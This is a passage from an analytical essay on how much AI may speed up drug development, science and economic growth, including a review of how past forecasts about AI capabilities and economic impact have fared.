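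Biologists had a similar resource for proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the functions in cells. A protein's shape helps determine what it does, and determining that shape by experiment could take months or years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had collected over about half a century. AlphaFold then predicted more than 200 million structures, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Few other questions in biology have a comparable set of carefully measured answers to train on.

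Where the data don't exist, robots may be able to collect them faster. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, with AI choosing the recipes. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the laboratory hadn't discovered any new materials, because automated analysis had misidentified some samples and others were already known. The robots could work around the clock, but people had to check the results afterwards because the analysis software wasn't reliable enough.

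### How much faster a drug could reach patients

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, three for discovery and seven for trials and approval. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take seven years, so development would be only 1.43 times as fast.

| Change | Years of discovery | Years of trials and approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 7 | 1.43 |
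| Instant discovery, trials a third shorter | 0 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Instant discovery, trials half as long | 0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Instant discovery, one year of trials | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Real trials take longer than in this example. The industry group BIO and two data firms tracked drugs from 2011 to 2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021). The main evidence on drugs that AI helped to discover is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), which covers results up to 2023.

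| Stage | Average length | All drugs that pass | AI-discovered drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly safety | 2.3 years | 52% | 88% (21 of 24) |
| Phase II, first test of whether it works | 3.6 years | 29% | 40% (4 of 10) |
| Phase III, large trials | 3.3 years | 58% | too few to say |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% | too few to say |
| Whole path | 10.5 years | 7.9% | – |

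If AI-discovered drugs kept up these rates and did as well as others in the last two stages, 18% would win approval, more than twice the usual share. But with only ten drugs in Phase II, the true success rate in that phase could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. There is fairly good evidence that AI designs safer molecules, but the evidence is still weak that it picks better biological targets, which is where most drugs fail.

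Individual drugs have advanced further since then. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Takeda reported in December 2025 that its psoriasis drug zasocitinib had succeeded in Phase III. The drug's original developers used physics simulations as well as machine learning, so its success is only partly due to AI.

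Raising success rates produces more drugs from the same number of trials, but it doesn't make each trial faster. Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, which is consistent with how trial sizes are calculated. To detect an effect reliably, researchers need roughly 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the effect relative to the normal variation between patients. If d is 0.2, each group needs 400 patients. A drug with twice the effect needs only 100 per group, and a company can recruit them much sooner.

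Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine was first authorised less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. This was possible because the vaccine worked extremely well, infections were common enough to show this within months, and governments paid companies to run stages of development at the same time. A drug meant to prevent dementia has none of these advantages. Researchers have to wait years to see who develops the disease, unless regulators accept an early sign such as a blood test result. AI could help find such signs, but proving that they predict the disease also takes long studies.

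Advocates can also reply that many trials can run at the same time. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates, and companies could pay for the trials and find the patients, ten times as many drugs would eventually reach the market each year. The length of trials would only delay the increase. But that delay is the main issue for a ten-year forecast, because a drug that enters Phase I in January 2027 and takes the average time will win approval in mid-2037.

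### Whether AI could narrow or slow science

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that the number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they consider, stayed constant or slowed. They conclude that the amount of research isn't the main constraint, and argue that increasing it won't help if the bottleneck is elsewhere. AI could even hinder progress by making it easier to produce papers without understanding the subject. In an earlier review, they found 17 fields in which researchers using machine learning had let information from their test data leak into training, which made the results of at least 294 papers look better than they were.

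The largest study of AI's effect on science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026), which covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards questions that already have plenty of data, which fits the success of AlphaFold and weather models.

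More papers also mean more work for reviewers. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Reviewers have started using AI too. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had written or substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences.

These findings do only limited damage to the advocates' case. Ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, which would explain part of the lead of those who use it. The loss of topics is also small compared with the gain in output, if the extra papers have some value. If discoveries get harder to find, progress would have slowed far more without the 500-fold rise in papers, so extra effort does help. Most of the AI use in the Nature study was older machine learning for analysing data, and a system that can refute a central hypothesis of computer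 science on its own may do more than add papers on popular topics.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument about understanding and checking. Lean can check mathematical proofs, but no program can confirm that a biologist measured the right thing. If AI generates many more plausible claims in biology before laboratories get faster at testing them, researchers will spend more of their time deciding which to believe.

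### AI in hospitals

Patients benefit from a discovery only when hospitals use it. The best test so far of AI in hospital use is a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that radiologists using AI had 44% less reading work. Hospitals that already use one radiologist per scan, as is normal in the United States, would save less work.

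The trial started recruiting in 2021 and its full results came out in 2026, when the software was about five years old. Hospitals that wait for evidence this good will be using AI several generations behind the best available.

Newer systems look far more capable, but the evidence comes from simulated cases, where it is easier to collect. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which the company's system and generalist doctors worked through such cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the AI was right 83% of the time and doctors with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Simulated patients answer every question and never withhold symptoms out of embarrassment, and the study couldn't measure health outcomes.

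Demand for radiologists has kept growing, although AI has read scans well for years. Deena Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that radiologists earned 48% more than in 2015. They spend only about 36% of their time interpreting images. Cutting that time by 44%, as AI did in Sweden, would free about 16% of their working time, enough to handle about 19% more patients. Doctors also order more scans when scans become cheaper.

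### From discoveries to output by 2036

Suppose new technology normally raises TFP by 1% a year, and that from the start of 2029 AI makes ten years' worth of discoveries every year. How much this adds to output by the end of 2036 depends on how long discoveries take to come into use.

| Delay between discovery and use | Years of normal progress in use by the end of 2036 | Average TFP growth, 2027 to 2036 |
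|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 8.5% a year |
| 2 years | 64 | 6.6% |
| 5 years | 37 | 3.8% |
| 8 years | 10 | 1.0% |

A better algorithm can be in use within weeks, while a new drug or aircraft engine takes many years. So even if Forethought's claim came true in 2029, a typical delay of five years would keep growth from discoveries in single digits for the decade. Most of the boom would come in the late 2030s. GDP would also exclude part of the benefit in medicine, because longer lives don't count as output. A cure that replaces years of expensive treatment can even lower GDP.

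Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett go further in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They cite an official estimate that private research and development added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Ten times that contribution would be 2 points a year, enough to roughly double today's growth but far short of explosive growth. The official estimate is probably too low, because it is hard for official statistics to include what other firms and countries gain from an invention. Erdil and Barnett have since founded a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the case for broad automation.

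Their second argument, which doesn't depend on the estimate, is that researchers do much more than think. They handle equipment, manage staff, negotiate with suppliers and notice when an experiment looks wrong. AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, and firms would already be using it for those. Automating accounts or a warehouse benefits a company within the year, but the benefits of automating drug research have to wait for the trials.

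## What forecasters expect and how past forecasts fared

Many people who publish forecasts about AI have a company to run or a public position to defend. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict events, collected forecasts from a broader group of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute paid participants, who spent about eight hours on the survey on average.

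### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues asked respondents how likely each of three descriptions was to match AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
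- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used, and an ability counts only if AI can perform the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their combined 61% for moderate or rapid progress is almost the same as the AI experts' 62%.

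Despite this, they expected economic growth to stay close to its recent rate.

| Median forecast of yearly US GDP growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

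In the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% interval for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1.0% to 7.0%. The typical AI expert gave only a 10% chance of growth of 9.3% or more. Few respondents therefore expected double-digit growth, even 15 years after AI had surpassed people at most tasks.

In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, comparing AI with electricity, cars and computers. Karger and colleagues also list ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. This is one reason they forecast lower growth in GDP (3.5%) than in labour productivity (4.0%).

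The near-term figures average growth over 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. If growth was 2.3% in each of the first two years, it would have to be about 4% in each of the last three to average 3.3%. The forecasts for the late 2040s are a better guide to what economists think such AI would do.

### Uncertainty and disagreement among economists

Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probabilities for growth up to 2030 and divided the variance, a measure of spread, into four parts.

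| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Their disagreements with each other are almost entirely about what AI would do to the economy (16.1 of 16.4 points). The split is nearly the same in the forecasts for 2050.

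This result depends partly on how little growth the economists expect from rapid AI progress. If one economist gives the rapid scenario a 5% chance, another gives it 25%, and both think it would add 0.8 percentage points to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.16 points. If both thought it would add 10 points, their forecasts would differ by 2 points. Beliefs about AI progress therefore affect forecasts much more among people who expect highly capable AI to bring explosive growth. That may be why Cunningham, who compared published forecasts from a much wider range of people, concluded that the disagreement was mainly about AI.

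Two economists who chose the same scenario may also have imagined different AI systems. Karger and colleagues accept that this would appear in their results as disagreement about economics, but they think the effect was small because the written explanations described broadly similar systems.

### Criticisms of the survey

Only 147 (3%) of the 4,866 experts the institute contacted completed the survey. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which hardly changed them, but they couldn't adjust for opinions about AI.

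Bayesian Investor, one of the superforecasters, suggests in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that the AI company employees who had seen the least impact from AI may have been the most willing to take time off work for the survey. There is no direct evidence for this, but it is consistent with the AI experts' forecasts being far below those of Amodei and other company leaders.

The blogger's own forecast, from a related survey in February 2026, was growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with an 80% interval of 11 to 85%. At that rate, the economy would become about 260 times as large in those 20 years, compared with 1.6 times as large at the economists' 2.5%.

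Bayesian Investor also objects to treating capability and diffusion as separate questions over such a long period, because AI that can found and run companies doesn't have to wait for existing firms to adopt it. This is the most serious criticism, since slow adoption was the economists' main reason for expecting modest growth. New companies would still need customers, sites and permits, so they would probably shorten the delays rather than remove them. The blogger doesn't expect AI's effects on the economy to become obvious until about early 2030, so the dispute with the other respondents is mostly about what happens after that.

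Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. In February 2026, the institute put similar questions to another panel, which gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts. Reliance on past growth rates could explain why the forecasts barely changed, but so could a settled belief that even very capable AI wouldn't change growth much.

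AI has progressed faster than respondents expected in at least one field, programming, though robots are much further behind. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a working week already exceeds what the slow scenario describes for programming in 2030, at least on tidy test tasks.

### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to come due. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI on three other tests.

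The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the total was 0.01 million. So a general distrust of new technology doesn't explain their error about AI.

Forecasts about harder mathematics were further off. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems that each carried a $1 million prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert on a panel of 339 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI's system solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, as officially stated. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, though that question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

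Even AI specialists have had to revise their forecasts within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She put the chance of less than 15 hours at 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

That estimate was still below 24 hours, but it had more than doubled in under three months. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. In November, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours on METR's new tasks, so the January forecast was too low and the revised one looks too high so far.

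Cotra had also listed things that AI probably wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026. One was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By October, a Claude model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis largely on its own.

The expert panel made a similar mistake in the spring, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

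People who expect fast progress have predicted AI test scores more accurately than others, but they have underestimated AI revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
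|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave forecasters an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that with the correct figure, even those who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

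Cotra made the same error for 2025 and then forecast $110 billion for December 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November. Their total of about $118 billion already exceeds Cotra's forecast, even without xAI.

### Radiologists, self-driving cars and code

The best-known failed forecast about AI and jobs is from 2016. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

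The forecast was roughly right about AI's ability to read scans, but demand for radiologists has kept growing. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

Forecasts about self-driving cars, by contrast, failed mainly because they overestimated the technology, which couldn't yet drive safely without a person. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous car in commercial service by 2021, but Argo AI, the company it backed to develop the technology, closed in 2022. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car.

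In March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. By October he was describing the 90% forecast as true inside Anthropic, but it wasn't true of programming in general. When the twelve months ended, Claude Code was writing about 4% of the changes on GitHub. Other AI tools would have had to write more than twenty times as much as Claude Code for AI's overall share to reach 90%.

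Amodei's forecast about AI-written code was close for a few leading companies but far too early for everyone else. Even where AI writes most of the code, as at Google DeepMind, people still steer or contribute to most changes, so the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much labour it replaces.

### *AI 2027* after twenty months

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to score than most scenarios because it included dates and numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that progress in the first year was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a change the scenario expected to take 12 months would take about 18.

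OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion. AI's score on SWE-bench Verified was behind it, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%. The authors also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began. The 65% figure is an average that weights each category equally. Weighting the 15 predictions equally instead gives 75%, because nearly half concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule.

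In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90%. The scenario's political predictions had fared worse. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but AI Futures Project saw no sign of this. In the spring, a separate project, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or too early to test.

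Two of the scenario's numbers for the end of 2026 now look close or even low. It had the leading company earning $55 billion a year, which Anthropic has passed. It also had AI software research going 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. That estimate isn't directly comparable, because it measures overall progress against an earlier period.

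The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. At the end of 2025, it expected slower progress than it had at the start of the year. In April 2026, it moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, 2026).

So far, *AI 2027* has predicted the growth of AI companies well, but its forecasts of AI capability have been somewhat too fast. It is too early to judge its most important predictions, that AI takes over AI research in 2027 and then transforms the economy. It is also too early to judge Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, though Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers it unlikely to come true.

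### Whether the errors form a pattern

The Olympiad and radiologist forecasts suggest that forecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how quickly it will change the world. But carmakers overestimated what AI would be able to do, as did the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. *AI 2027* expected scores on software tests to rise faster, and revenue to grow slightly more slowly, than they did.

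The kind of task explains the errors better. AI has beaten expectations mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, up from an earlier expectation of about four times. AI has fallen short of expectations where it has to act in the physical world or handles only part of a job. Revenue fits this explanation too, since a company can buy an AI subscription without reorganising. But revenue measures only what customers pay, and most firms still report no gain in productivity.

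This explanation is a guess based on about a dozen cases that weren't chosen at random. People still quote Hinton and Musk, for example, because they were famous and wrong. Lists of questions fixed in advance are better evidence. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded all 69 of its year-ahead forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, although the forecasters chose their own questions and graded their own answers. The tournament's four misses on AI aren't independent, because faster progress in language models contributed to all of them.

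Sceptics have fewer recorded failures partly because they give fewer dates and numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, give no growth figure that could turn out wrong. Their forecast about AI discovering new science, which did include a date, has already proved wrong.

Hardly any long-range forecasts of AI's effect on growth have reached their target dates. The oldest on Cunningham's list date from March 2023, and most cover about ten years. The first results from the institute's survey will arrive in 2030, and Moll's bet with MacAskill runs until the end of 2033. In the closest precedent, David and Wright expected computers to bring a lasting surge in productivity that never arrived, but that is a single case.

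Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between how well people did on the first 38 questions and what they believed about risks to humanity by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Extending the trend in AI time horizons implies that AI will complete software projects of more than two years by the end of 2030. That is hard to reconcile with extending the trend in US GDP, which implies growth of about 2% a year.
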